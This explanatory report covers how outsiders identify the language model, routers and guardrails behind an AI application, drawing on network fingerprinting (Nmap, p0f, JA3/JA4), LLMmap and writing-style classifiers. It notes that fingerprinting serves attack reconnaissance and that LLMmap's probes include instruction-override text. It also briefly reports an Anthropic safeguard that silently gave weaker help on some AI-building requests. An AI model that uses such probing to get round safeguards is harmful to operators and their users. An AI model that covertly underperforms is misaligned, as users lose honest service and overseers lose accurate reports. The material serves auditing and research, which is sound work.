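# Identifying which model and safeguards sit behind a deployed AI application from outside

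## What an outsider can and cannot see of an AI application

Most chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes its answers piece by piece. The company offering the product often did not train the model. It may rent access from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or run a model whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download, often without telling users which model it uses. Researchers have developed methods for identifying the model from outside, and related methods for identifying the safety filters that check the traffic. In this field, a fingerprint is a pattern in a system's observable behaviour that distinguishes it from other systems. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) defines LLM fingerprinting as identifying the specific LLM behind a system,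 down to its version.

A product's name may not reveal which model it was built on. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, presented Composer 2 as its own new model. Its executives later acknowledged that the work had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from its own training. An outsider who identified Composer 2 as Kimi K2.5 would therefore have been right about its origin but would have missed the additional training that, by Cursor's account, used most of the computing.

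### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support chatbot about a refund. The customer sees a text box and a product name. The shop's software sends the question to an endpoint, the network address where a provider answers requests for a named model. Unlike the customer, the shop's developer can see the raw reply, which includes a field naming the model, a count of the text processed and a code for why the reply ended.

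The developer sees less if the shop buys through a gateway, a company that resells many providers' models through one address. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, point out that a gateway's clients cannot observe how it routes requests, which upstream model it selects, what settings it applies or how it calculates the bill. The customer and the developer both have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights or code.

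An input guardrail may screen the customer's question before the model receives it. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use, inside or outside the model, and a guardrail is a safeguard separate from the main model that screens its inputs or outputs. Many guardrails are classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller automated systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a restricted task or when it produces a harmful output. If the input guardrail flags the question, the model never receives it and the customer gets a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Claude Fable 5 also cover files, stored memory and web search results, so material that the user never typed can trigger a block.

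Before a customer's question reaches the model, the application adds a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about tone, subject and limits. It may also search a collection of documents, such as a shop's returns policy, and add what it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The customer doesn't see the system prompt, and sees the documents only if the application cites them. Both can change the answer a good deal. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) notes that when the system prompt is much longer than the question, the reply may depend heavily on text the customer never sees.

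The request may next reach a router, which decides which of several models answers it. ChatGPT has had one since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5 as a system of models behind a router that switches to deeper reasoning when needed. It cited William Falcon, head of the AI platform Lightning AI, as saying that nobody outside could rule out similar routing in GPT-4. In September 2025 OpenAI also began testing a safety router, which moved individual sensitive or emotional messages to another model. The Decoder reported that users received no notice. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This disclosure depends on the application giving the model correct information about itself, since models without that information often name the wrong maker.

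Applications now vary widely in how much they tell users about which model answered. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, the user by default sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that answered. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who turn on the same fallback get this information in the response data, but they decide whether to tell their customers. Cursor's "Auto" setting tells users much less. In *Auto mode*, a thread on the company's forum, a staff member said that Cursor did not know which model would answer a query until the answer was complete. In a later request on the same forum, *Show which model handled each step when using Auto mode*, a user complained that the interface still displayed only the word "Auto".

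The chosen model processes everything it has received as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position in the reply, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it. This drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model assigns 70 percent to "yes" and 30 percent to "no", a temperature of 0.5 changes those to about 84 and 16 percent, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 60 and 40. Near zero, the software draws the most likely token almost every time.

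The probabilities usually stay on the server. Some services return them on request as log-probabilities, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, and OpenAI documents this option for developers. The customer at the shop sees only the words the system sampled.

Sampling is the main reason why the same model gives different answers to the same question. Rounding in the computation can also vary with how a server groups simultaneous requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that variation can change which one the model picks. Microsoft lets developers fix the seed for the random draw but still warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Testers cannot always reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature. The gateway OpenRouter lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports, and ignores it if a developer sends it. Two different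 replies therefore do not prove that the model has changed, so a tester has to collect many replies and compare how often each kind occurs.

An output guardrail may check the reply before it is sent, because an input that looks harmless can still lead to a harmful answer. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe how the input guardrail can refuse, the model can refuse because of its safety training, and the output guardrail can withhold what the model wrote. To the customer, all three may look like the same apology. According to *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026), professional testers also often struggle to tell a guardrail's block from a model's refusal. Developers can tell more easily when the provider labels the event. OpenAI returns a specific code when its content filter has removed something, and Anthropic returns a refusal code that usually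 names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology.

Finally, the reply reaches the screen, often streamed in pieces while the model is still writing. A safeguard can stop it partway through. The application may also have edited the reply. *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025) describes systems in which a second component strips or reformats a model's text, removing stylistic habits that could have identified the model. Users can also observe timing, but it is just as ambiguous. When an Anthropic model declines a streamed request before writing anything and another model takes over, the wait for the first piece of text includes the declined attempt.

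### Four questions that need different evidence

Answering "Which model is this?" requires comparing the application with many known models. In closed-set identification, the tester chooses from a fixed list, so the method always returns a name from that list, even if the true model is too new to be on it. Open-set identification allows for a model that is not on the list, but someone has to set a threshold for accepting a match. Li and colleagues found that a stricter threshold rejected more unlisted models, but also more correct identifications.

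The question "Is it the model named?" is narrower, and it matters most to someone who pays for a particular model. The tester needs reference samples, which are outputs from a trusted copy of the named model, and checks whether the endpoint's outputs could plausibly have come from the same source. The tester is looking for model substitution, where the endpoint serves a different model from the one named, or partial substitution, where it does so for only some requests. The tester can establish that an endpoint fails the comparison without learning which model is running instead.

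An outsider can check whether an endpoint has changed since last month by comparing its current replies with a record of earlier ones, without needing a trusted copy. Some services also return a code called system_fingerprint, which Microsoft tells developers to monitor for backend changes. Lin and colleagues treat a new value as a good sign that the model may have been switched. But the code comes from the party under examination, and the replies themselves can change for several reasons, including a rewritten system prompt.

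An outsider has the least evidence about which safeguards are in place. A model's answer can run to hundreds of words, each of them a small clue to which model wrote it. A guardrail's verdict, as Yang and colleagues point out, is often just "safe" or "unsafe". The outsider can only infer that verdict from what gets refused.

An outsider can gather evidence on any of these questions through active or passive fingerprinting. Active fingerprinting means sending chosen inputs and reading the replies. Passive fingerprinting means only observing ordinary traffic or text, as when a company inspects the logs of a tool its staff already use. Active fingerprinting lets the tester pick questions on which models differ, but it requires access, and the operator may notice it. Terms vary between papers. Bhardwaj and Mishra call active fingerprinting "static" and passive fingerprinting "dynamic", while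 *Say Shibboleth* uses "blind" for work from outputs alone.

### How often a test is wrong

Two numbers describe how reliable a test for substitution is. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest endpoints, or of audits of them, that the test wrongly flags. Power is the probability that the test flags a substitution when one has occurred.

If 50 of 1,000 endpoints secretly serve a different model, a test with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and a power of 80 percent will, on average, flag 40 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 that serve the stated model. About a third of the 59 flags are therefore false, and the proportion is higher if substitution is rarer. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false flag. An endpoint that serves the stated model and is tested every month, with independent results, has about a 22 percent chance of being flagged at least once within a year.

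A test's power depends on how the provider substitutes the model. If an endpoint swaps the model on one request in ten, about nine tenths of the tester's sample is genuine, and a test that reliably catches a complete swap may miss it. A power figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of substitution and the number of queries it assumes.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint comes from behaviour that a model already has as a by-product of its training data and design. A watermark is a signal that someone plants deliberately, such as a faint statistical pattern in all the text a model writes or a secret phrase that produces a prearranged reply. Only someone who knows the planted signal can check for it, usually the model's owner or a party the owner has told, so an outsider with no influence over the training has to work with fingerprints.

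The literature uses "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) notes that authors often conflate the two. In its own usage, a watermark identifies text as machine-written, while a fingerprint traces a model to its source and may be "injected" or "intrinsic". The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise counts planted marks as "invasive" fingerprints. This report follows *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which classes planted marks with watermarks.

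### Why providers keep quiet and why others want to know

Li and colleagues give three reasons for withholding a model's name: flexible upgrades, less exposure to attacks designed for a specific model, and freedom to customise the service. Bhardwaj and Mishra add the protection of proprietary designs. Providers themselves sometimes give more mundane reasons. A Cursor staff member said that showing the model would require infrastructure changes and was not a priority, and that "Auto" was for people who did not want to learn about models.

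Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the security argument, which is that hiding the model's name protects an application only as long as nobody can infer it. Something similar happened with a hidden safeguard in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with a measure that quietly gave users weaker help on some requests about building advanced AI. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the measure was disclosed in a 319-page safety document and that, after an outcry, the company agreed within days to make it visible. Anthropic explained, in a statement covered in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while an invisible one could be narrower and ship sooner. The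 company called this "the wrong tradeoff". On that account, secrecy allowed a faster release but left users unaware of when they were getting less than they had asked for.

Commercial motives are harder to document because a provider would not publish them. Lin and colleagues write that gateways may advertise a premium model while passing requests to cheaper or weaker ones, often to save money or time.

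Customers want to know which model they are using because prices depend on the model, and because it can help explain why a tool got worse. The Cursor user who asked for labels wanted to know whether a bad answer meant the router had picked a lighter model. Companies vet their suppliers, Bhardwaj and Mishra note, and some set different internal rules for different models. A model's owner may suspect that a service is breaking the model's licence, for example by selling access to a model released for non-commercial use only. Evaluators need to know because a test score for one model is unreliable if another model wrote some of the answers. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model served each reply when a fallback occurs, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Attackers want to know because many attacks work better against a model they have identified. Pasquini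 and colleagues place fingerprinting in the reconnaissance phase of an attack, alongside the much older practice of identifying a remote computer's operating system.

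## Network fingerprinting and the defences against it

Attackers have long wanted to know which operating system a remote computer runs, because a break-in technique usually works against only one system or program. Administrators want to know too, to find machines with known flaws. *Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting* (Smart, Malan and Jahanian, 2000) reports that the free scanner Nmap could check a network of 254 machines in a few seconds and that its database had entries for 21 versions of Linux. Researchers who identify language models have borrowed several network fingerprinting methods and much of the vocabulary.

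### Banner grabbing

Many network services send a banner when someone connects, a line of text that gives the software's name and often its version. Reading it is called banner grabbing. Chauhan (2018), in *Practical Network Scanning*, describes how testers used to connect to a machine with Telnet, an early remote login program, and read the operating system's name in the banner. The method was not very accurate, because an administrator could turn the banner off or change it to mislead attackers.

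The web's equivalents of banners are the User-Agent field, where a browser names itself, and the Server field, where a web server can do the same. Both are plain text, and the sender can write anything in them.

### Active probing with Nmap

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets, and each packet starts with a header of control fields. Public standards define the fields but leave many details open, and the programmers of each operating system settled those details in their own way. For instance, the standard for TCP, a protocol for setting up and maintaining connections, does not specify the order of the optional header fields, so the order differs between systems.

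Nmap exploits these differences. It first looks for open and closed ports, the numbered entry points at which a machine accepts or rejects connections. According to Nmap's documentation, it then sends up to 16 packets, some ordinary and some with combinations of settings that a normal program would not use. It records dozens of attributes of the replies, such as the order of the options, the numbers the machine uses to start new connections, and how much of a rejected packet the error message includes. Some of the differences are bugs. For example, Nmap's developers found that certain HP and Xerox printers return one of the probe's identification numbers with its two bytes swapped.

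The scanner then compares the results with a database of known systems. The database held over 450 fingerprints when Smart and colleagues wrote, and now holds more than 2,600, according to Nmap's *OS Detection*.

### Passive observation with p0f

The tool p0f, by the security researcher Michal Zalewski, fingerprints machines by reading packets that are passing anyway, without sending probes. It often needs only one packet, the SYN that a client sends to open a TCP connection. Nmap's documentation describes passive fingerprinting as harder than active, since ordinary traffic rarely contains the odd settings that produce revealing replies.

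A sample result in *p0f v3* (Zalewski, 2012) shows how the matching works. A packet arrived with a remaining lifetime of 120 and a window size of 65,535.

The lifetime, or time-to-live, is a counter that stops packets from circulating forever. Each router lowers it by one and discards the packet if it reaches zero. According to APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023), Linux, Macs and phones start the counter at 64, Windows at 128 and most networking equipment at 255. These values are far apart, and few targets are more than 20 routers away, so an observer can usually recover the starting value by rounding up to the nearest of the three. In the sample, 120 rounds up to 128, so the packet had crossed eight routers.

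The window size is the amount of data that the sender of the packet is ready to accept before the other side must wait for an acknowledgement. It too has defaults that differ between systems. Debian's *p0f.fp*, the signature file that the Linux distribution Debian supplies with p0f, includes these values for a client's opening packet:

| System | Starting lifetime | Window size |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP | 128 | 65,535 or 16,384 |
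| Windows 7 or 8 | 128 | 8,192 |
| BlackBerry | 128 | 65,535 |
| Mac OS X | 64 | 65,535 |
| FreeBSD | 64 | 65,535 |
| Linux 3.11 and newer | 64 | 20 times the largest segment the client accepts |

The sample packet's starting lifetime of 128 rules out Mac OS X, FreeBSD and Linux, and its window of 65,535 rules out Windows 7 and 8, which leaves Windows XP and BlackBerry. BlackBerry's signature includes a timestamp among the TCP options, and the sample packet has none, so p0f reports Windows XP. The order of the options also separates Mac OS X from FreeBSD, which have the same lifetime and window in the table.

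When p0f finds no exact match, it allows a few small differences and marks the match as "fuzzy". It also has generic signatures, such as one for the whole Windows NT family, which it uses only when no specific signature fits. If those fail too, it reports no match, which makes it an open-set method. CERT, a computer security centre that published its own update to an older p0f database, notes that the tool's effectiveness still depends on up-to-date signatures. Debian still distributes a signature file whose newest Windows entry is "7 or 8".

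Zalewski's tool also compares connections over time. If the clock readings from one address jump back and forth, several machines probably share that address. A server signature that changes between connections suggests load balancing, in which an operator spreads requests across several servers.

### Encrypted connections

Most internet traffic is now encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. An observer cannot read the encrypted contents, but can normally read the client's opening message, the ClientHello, because it is sent before encryption starts. It lists the ciphers (encryption methods) and extensions (optional features) that the client supports. These lists depend on the client's software, so they can help identify that software.

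Three researchers at the software company Salesforce released a fingerprint of this message, JA3, in 2017. According to Fastly, a content delivery company, JA3 writes the TLS version, the ciphers, the extensions and two lists describing the elliptic curves that the client can use as one string of numbers. A hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code, then reduces the string to 32 characters. This code is easy to store and share, but a small change in the message produces a completely different code, so JA3 values can't be used to measure how similar two messages are.

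A match often identifies a software library rather than an application. In an example from APNIC's article, Sliver, a hacking framework, and Addigy, a product for managing Apple devices, both use the programming language Go, and their clients have the same fingerprint. Their servers reply differently, however. Althouse therefore recommends combining the client's fingerprint with the server's in *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S*. For example, servers of the anonymity network Tor always reply to the standard Tor client in the same way, so matching both fingerprints gives more confidence that the traffic is Tor.

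### Detecting a firewall

A firewall blocks traffic that breaks its rules, and a web application firewall applies such rules to the contents of web requests. Testers can detect a web application firewall by comparing a site's replies to an ordinary request and to one that resembles an attack. The wording of the block page, the error code or an added header field may point to a particular product. According to Nmap's manual, testers can also use the scanner to try to determine the type of packet filter or firewall.

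A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the machine may have ignored the probe or a firewall may have dropped it on the way. According to Nmap's documentation, a firewall can prevent a correct match in this way. Nmap's database therefore generally does not require replies to the probes that firewalls are most likely to drop. Someone testing an AI application faces a similar ambiguity when a refusal could come from the model or from a guardrail.

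### Hiding the system

Removing a banner removes the easiest clue but doesn't change how the system behaves. Faking one can attract attention. Zalewski's tool recognises web software mainly by the order and syntax of its header fields, and uses the declared name only to check whether it is false. If a program is identified as Firefox in its headers but orders the fields like another program, the tool finds a mismatch. Some mismatches have an innocent cause, such as a proxy that forwards requests for other machines.

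Smart and colleagues built a "fingerprint scrubber", a gateway between a local network and the internet that rewrites packets to remove the behavioural clues that distinguish one system from another. It puts the known TCP options into one standard order, and adds a random number to the sequence numbers of each new connection to hide how the machine generated them. It also cuts error messages to the same length and discards TCP probes that do not begin with the normal opening exchange.

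In tests without the scrubber, Nmap consistently identified machines running FreeBSD, Solaris, Windows NT and Linux. With the scrubber, it made 14 guesses for the FreeBSD machine, all wrong. The gateway carried about 87 megabits per second with or without scrubbing, which was close to the link's limit, so this test could not have revealed a slowdown that occurs only at higher speeds. In another test, the scrubber handled about 2,700 connections a second, roughly as many as plain forwarding, while a conventional proxy that copied data between two separate connections handled about 300.

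These results concern the Nmap of 2000, which used nine tests. The paper also acknowledges gaps in the scrubber, which did nothing about banners because each application would need its own treatment. The scrubber could not generally hide timing, such as how a machine recovers after a packet goes missing. Random delays would slow the traffic, and according to the paper, some recovery methods would remain easy to tell apart anyway. Every packet also had to pass through the gateway, so the protected network could have only one connection to the outside. Some rewriting had side effects. Clearing a flag that forbids routers to split a packet could break the procedure computers use to find the largest packet a route will carry, so users could turn that change off.

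Imitating another system is harder than hiding one. Smart and colleagues argued that a gateway only has to remove differences to hide a system, but has to add the right peculiarities in enough places to make an imitation plausible. They considered making every computer on a network look as if it ran OpenBSD, a system known for its security, but left this for future work. Operators of honeypots, decoy machines that attract attackers so that defenders can study them, need a convincing imitation.

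### Chrome's shuffling and JA4's answer

In November 2022, Adrian's *Intent to Ship* announced that Google's Chrome browser would send its TLS extensions in random order. The stated reason was that servers and network equipment might come to expect Chrome's fixed order, so that later changes to the browser could break them. CHEQ's *The Story of TLS Fingerprints* instead attributes such changes to privacy, and Bocharov and Martinetti's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* describes the shuffling as partly an attempt to disrupt JA3. Adrian's notice does mention fingerprinting of Chrome, but as something that makes servers more likely to break when the browser changes.

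Chrome's shuffling of TLS extensions severely weakened JA3, which depends on their order. In *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation*, Foote, Kumar and Woodson calculated that Chrome could produce nearly 15 factorial orders, or about a trillion, so practically every connection would have its own JA3 value. On Fastly's network, the share of Chrome clients with the browser's most common fingerprint began to fall sharply on January 20, 2023.

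JA4, which the company FoxIO released in September 2023, sorts the extensions before hashing them, so Chrome's shuffling of the list doesn't change the hash. A JA4 fingerprint has three parts. Bocharov and Martinetti explain one for Chrome on Linux whose first part is "t13d1516h2", which stands for a TCP connection, TLS version 1.3, a named domain, 15 ciphers, 16 extensions and the web protocol HTTP/2. The second part is a hash of the sorted ciphers, and the third is a hash of the sorted extensions together with the client's signature algorithms.

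JA4's separate parts help when a client changes only one feature. APNIC's article describes someone who scanned the internet while constantly changing the single cipher their client offered. Each change produced a new JA3 value but altered only the middle part of the JA4 fingerprint, so the monitoring company GreyNoise could track the scanner by the other two parts. Sliver's developers also tried randomness, with more than 400 lines of code that generate a different security certificate each time. A related fingerprint, JA4X, records how software builds a certificate and ignores the values inside it, so all of Sliver's default certificates have the same JA4X fingerprint.

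In these cases the randomness affected details that a fingerprint could ignore. JA4 is still easy to evade by deliberate imitation, and Bocharov and Martinetti, writing for the network company Cloudflare, concede that fingerprints "can be easily spoofed" and change often. Some Cloudflare customers, for example, blocked an unfamiliar JA3 value and then found that it belonged to a new browser release. Cloudflare now supplements each JA4 fingerprint with statistics on how traffic with that fingerprint behaved across its network over the past hour.

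### From network stacks to language models

LLMmap, a tool that identifies language models from their answers, takes its name from Nmap. Pasquini and colleagues, who built it, compare models to operating systems, which also respond to the same input in characteristically different ways. Model fingerprinting shares other problems with network fingerprinting. A list of known models goes out of date, just as a list of operating systems does. Two products built on the same base model may look alike, as two Go programs do, and a router can put several models behind one address, as a load balancer does with servers.

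Banner grabbing works poorly on language models. Pasquini and colleagues found that the output of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified it as GPT-4, and that the output of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. A false network banner usually means that somebody changed it, but a language model can give a false name without anyone intending it, because its answer comes from patterns in its training text.

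Network servers and language models differ most in how repeatable their replies are. According to APNIC's article, a server application always gives the same reply to the same ClientHello. Network stacks vary somewhat, but a database can list the variants. Some operating systems use more than a dozen window sizes, and a Linux server may need up to eight p0f signatures because it leaves out options that the client does not support. A language model samples its answer from far too many possibilities to list.

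Identifying a model can take many more observations than identifying a networked system, because the model's answers are sampled at random. If one system always starts its packets with a time-to-live of 64 and another with 128, a single packet usually separates them. Suppose instead that model A answers a certain question with "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, while model B does the reverse. If both models were equally likely at first, one "yes" makes A only 1.5 times as likely as B. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes 12 more "yes" than "no" answers, since 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130. If the model is A, the lead grows by one every five answers on average, so the tester needs about 60 queries. Better questions need fewer, but sorting cannot remove the randomness. JA4 can sort away Chrome's randomness because Chrome only shuffles a fixed set of items, whereas sampling changes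 the content of the answer and only the frequencies stay stable.

Those frequencies also depend on the setup. Pasquini and colleagues list system prompts and added components, such as document retrieval, as further obstacles that operating-system fingerprinting does not face in the same form. In the example above, an instruction to be cautious in the system prompt could make model A say "yes" only 40 percent of the time, and the tester could then no longer tell it from model B on that question.

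## Identifying a model from its answers

The simplest way to find out which model an application uses is to ask it, which is the chatbot version of banner grabbing, but this works badly. Pasquini and colleagues found that few of the models they tested could name themselves or their maker, and those that could were mostly open models. These usually gave only a family name such as Llama or Phi, which does not distinguish Llama 2 from Llama 3. Only one model, an early release from Mistral, gave its exact version. A developer can also put a different name in the system prompt, and the model will then usually give that name.

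Many wrong names have no such instruction behind them. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that misidentified themselves, including these:

| Model | Maker | Name in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute | OpenAI |
| SOLAR 10.7B | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat | ChatGPT |
| Nous Hermes 2 | Nous Research | ChatGPT |
| DeciLM-7B | Deci | MOSS, from a laboratory at Fudan University |
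| Gemma 1.1 7B | Google | Jasper or GPT-3 |
| Aya 23 8B | Cohere | Coral, another Cohere model |

They attribute most of these errors to the training data. Developers often train a model on text written by other models, typically OpenAI's, and the new model can learn to give that name as its own. Further training can also replace a correct name. The Llama models in their tests consistently named Meta or Llama, but a version with further training on medical data named OpenAI.

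When a model identifies itself as a competitor's, users may suspect that its maker has relabelled the competitor's product. The Chinese company iFlytek faced this suspicion when its Spark model appeared to confirm that OpenAI had developed it. The company blamed overlapping training data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. The outputs of those seven differed clearly from other models' outputs, so the paper attributed the wrong names to hallucination and ruled out copying. This is good evidence against relabelling, but it doesn't contradict the training-data explanation, because a company's own model, trained partly on ChatGPT's text, can write differently from ChatGPT and still give ChatGPT's name.

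Some recent models still misidentify themselves, at least when asked indirectly. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with role play, hypothetical stories and picture puzzles, using up to three follow-up questions. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0 to 82 percent, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest and GPT-5.4 Nano and Llama 3.3 70B near zero. The wrong answers most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rate was lower in newer versions, falling from 61 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent for K2.6, and from 74 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain designed the questions to cause errors, so a plain question would probably produce fewer. A language model graded the answers, and a manual check of some of them found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones.

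Repeatedly asking an application which model it uses helps little. Bhardwaj and Mishra had one model rewrite the question until another judged that the application had revealed its model's name. This method identified the right model in only 31.6 percent of cases, and never when the model was Qwen.

A wrong name is still a useful clue if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini wrongly identified itself as GPT-4, but Pasquini and colleagues found that the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified itself as Phi, so asking a model its name separates the two. LLMmap matches every answer to the models that tend to give it, regardless of whether the answer is true.

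### How LLMmap chooses its questions

LLMmap sends an application eight fixed questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The tester does not know the application's system prompt, sampling settings or any added components, which Pasquini and colleagues together call its prompting configuration. A good question therefore has to produce answers that differ between models but stay much the same when the configuration changes.

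They write both requirements as formulas. Let M(q) be the answer of model M to question q, let d be a measure of the distance between two answers, and let E stand for the average. To separate models, the tester wants the question that maximises the average distance over pairs of different models M and M′:

maximise E[ d( M(q), M′(q) ) ]

For stability, the tester wants the question that minimises the average distance over pairs of configurations s and s′ applied to the same model:

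minimise E[ d( s(M(q)), s′(M(q)) ) ]

A model gives the same answer to a simple sum every time, but that answer doesn't help identify it because nearly every other model gives it too. Asking for a poem is also a poor test, because two poems by the same model may differ as much as poems by two different models.

Several kinds of questions help identify a model. Some ask about its maker or training. Others are requests that models refuse because of their safety training. The wording of the refusal differs between models but changes little with the system prompt. Questions on contested topics are useful too, because safety training tends to produce a predictable stance. Malformed input, such as a message in several languages, shows how a model handles something unusual. Some of LLMmap's questions also include text meant to override the developer's instructions, which makes the answers more stable.

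Pasquini and colleagues built their set one question at a time rather than solving the two formulas directly. They started with about 50 promising questions, some written by hand and some generated by ChatGPT, and at each step added whichever one most improved the accuracy of the whole set. This is better than taking the eight questions that are strongest individually, because those may all separate the same models. A question that is weak by itself can be worth including if it separates two models that the other questions don't distinguish.

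### How LLMmap turns answers into a match

LLMmap first uses an embedding model to turn each question and each answer into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. LLMmap joins each question's vector to its answer's vector and compresses the pair to 384 numbers. A small neural network then combines the results from all eight pairs into a single vector for the application. The trainable part takes up about 30 megabytes, so it can run on an ordinary computer.

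In the closed-set version, a final layer maps this vector to one of the models on a fixed list. Adding a model to the list requires retraining the classifier.

The open-set version avoids retraining by keeping a database of vectors, each labeled with a model's name. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network that produces these vectors on pairs of answer sets. Training moved the two vectors closer together if both sets came from the same model under different configurations, and farther apart if they came from different models. To add a new model, the tester asks it the eight questions, ideally under several configurations, and stores the average vector. Nmap's database also grows by adding entries without changing the program.

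LLMmap compares vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. To calculate it, LLMmap multiplies each number in one vector by the corresponding number in the other, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

As a small example, suppose the vectors have three numbers instead of 384 and the database holds three models:

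- Model A: (3, 4, 0)
- Model B: (0, 3, 4)
- Model C: (4, 0, 3)

Each of these vectors has length 5. An unknown application produces the vector (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. Its similarity to A is (3 + 8 + 0) / 15, or 0.73, its similarity to B is (0 + 6 + 8) / 15, or 0.93, and its similarity to C is (4 + 0 + 6) / 15, or 0.67. The closest entry is B, so the tool returns "B".

Now suppose the application runs B, but B is not in the database. The closest remaining entry is A, with a similarity of 0.73, so a tool that always returns the closest entry wrongly identifies the model as A. A minimum similarity of 0.8 would prevent this error, because the tool would then return no match.

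A minimum similarity does not help if the unlisted model is closely related to a listed one. Suppose another application runs a fine-tuned version of A (A with some further training) and produces the vector (2, 2, 1). Its similarity to A is (6 + 8 + 0) / 15, or 0.93, which is as high as B's score when B was listed. The tool accepts "A", which correctly identifies the model's origin but not its version.

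Pasquini and colleagues found that a single distance cutoff did not reliably detect models missing from the database, because the typical distance to the closest entry varied a lot between models. They trained a second classifier to detect missing models using statistics of all the distances, such as their average, minimum and spread. It was right about 82 percent of the time in a test where half the models were missing, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

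### LLMmap's results on 42 models

The main test covered 42 models: three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and 36 open models, chosen mainly by number of downloads. Pasquini and colleagues simulated the applications and did not test anyone else's service. They wrote or collected 60 system prompts and used half for training and half for testing. They also divided the sampling settings and the templates for document retrieval and step-by-step reasoning between training and testing, so that LLMmap was tested on setups absent from its training data. About a fifth of the configurations used one of these templates. For training, they ran each model under 75 configurations.

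The closed-set version of LLMmap identified the right model in about 90 percent of cases with three questions and 95 percent with all eight, after which accuracy levelled off. Accuracy was at least 90 percent for every model except Llama 3 70B, which LLMmap identified about 85 percent of the time. It confused that model mainly with close relatives such as Smaug, Abacus AI's fine-tuned version.

The open-set version scored 91 percent on models the network had trained on. To simulate the arrival of a new model, Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on 41 of the 42 models, then added the remaining model's vector to the database. They did this for each model in turn, and the average score was 81 percent. The score was about 82 percent on ten newer models that had not been used to choose the questions. These last two figures are a better guide than 95 percent for a tool whose users keep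 adding new models.

### Recognising a model by its writing style

LLMmap also reached about 90 percent accuracy with 30 everyday requests picked at random, so replies to ordinary requests must contain clues too. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied these clues in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, collected 11,000 replies from each, and trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model. Given a single one of the remaining replies, the classifier identified the model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

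To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the replies and trained it again on the altered text:

| Change to the replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words put in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
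| Letters put in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice provides much of the evidence for which model wrote a text. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on", with fewer headings and less bold type. But the classifier's accuracy stayed above 90 percent after another model paraphrased or translated the text, so the models' answers must also differ in content. Sun and colleagues retrained the classifier after each change, so these figures apply to a tester who knows how an application alters its text and has examples altered the same way.

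The differences are much smaller within a family. With four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 59.8 percent, against 25 percent for guessing.

Style classifiers have the same problem with missing models as other closed-set methods. Sun and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the others and checked how it labelled the missing model's replies. When Grok was left out, the classifier labelled 82.8 percent of Grok's replies as ChatGPT. A tester without Grok on the list would have seen a consistent but wrong result.

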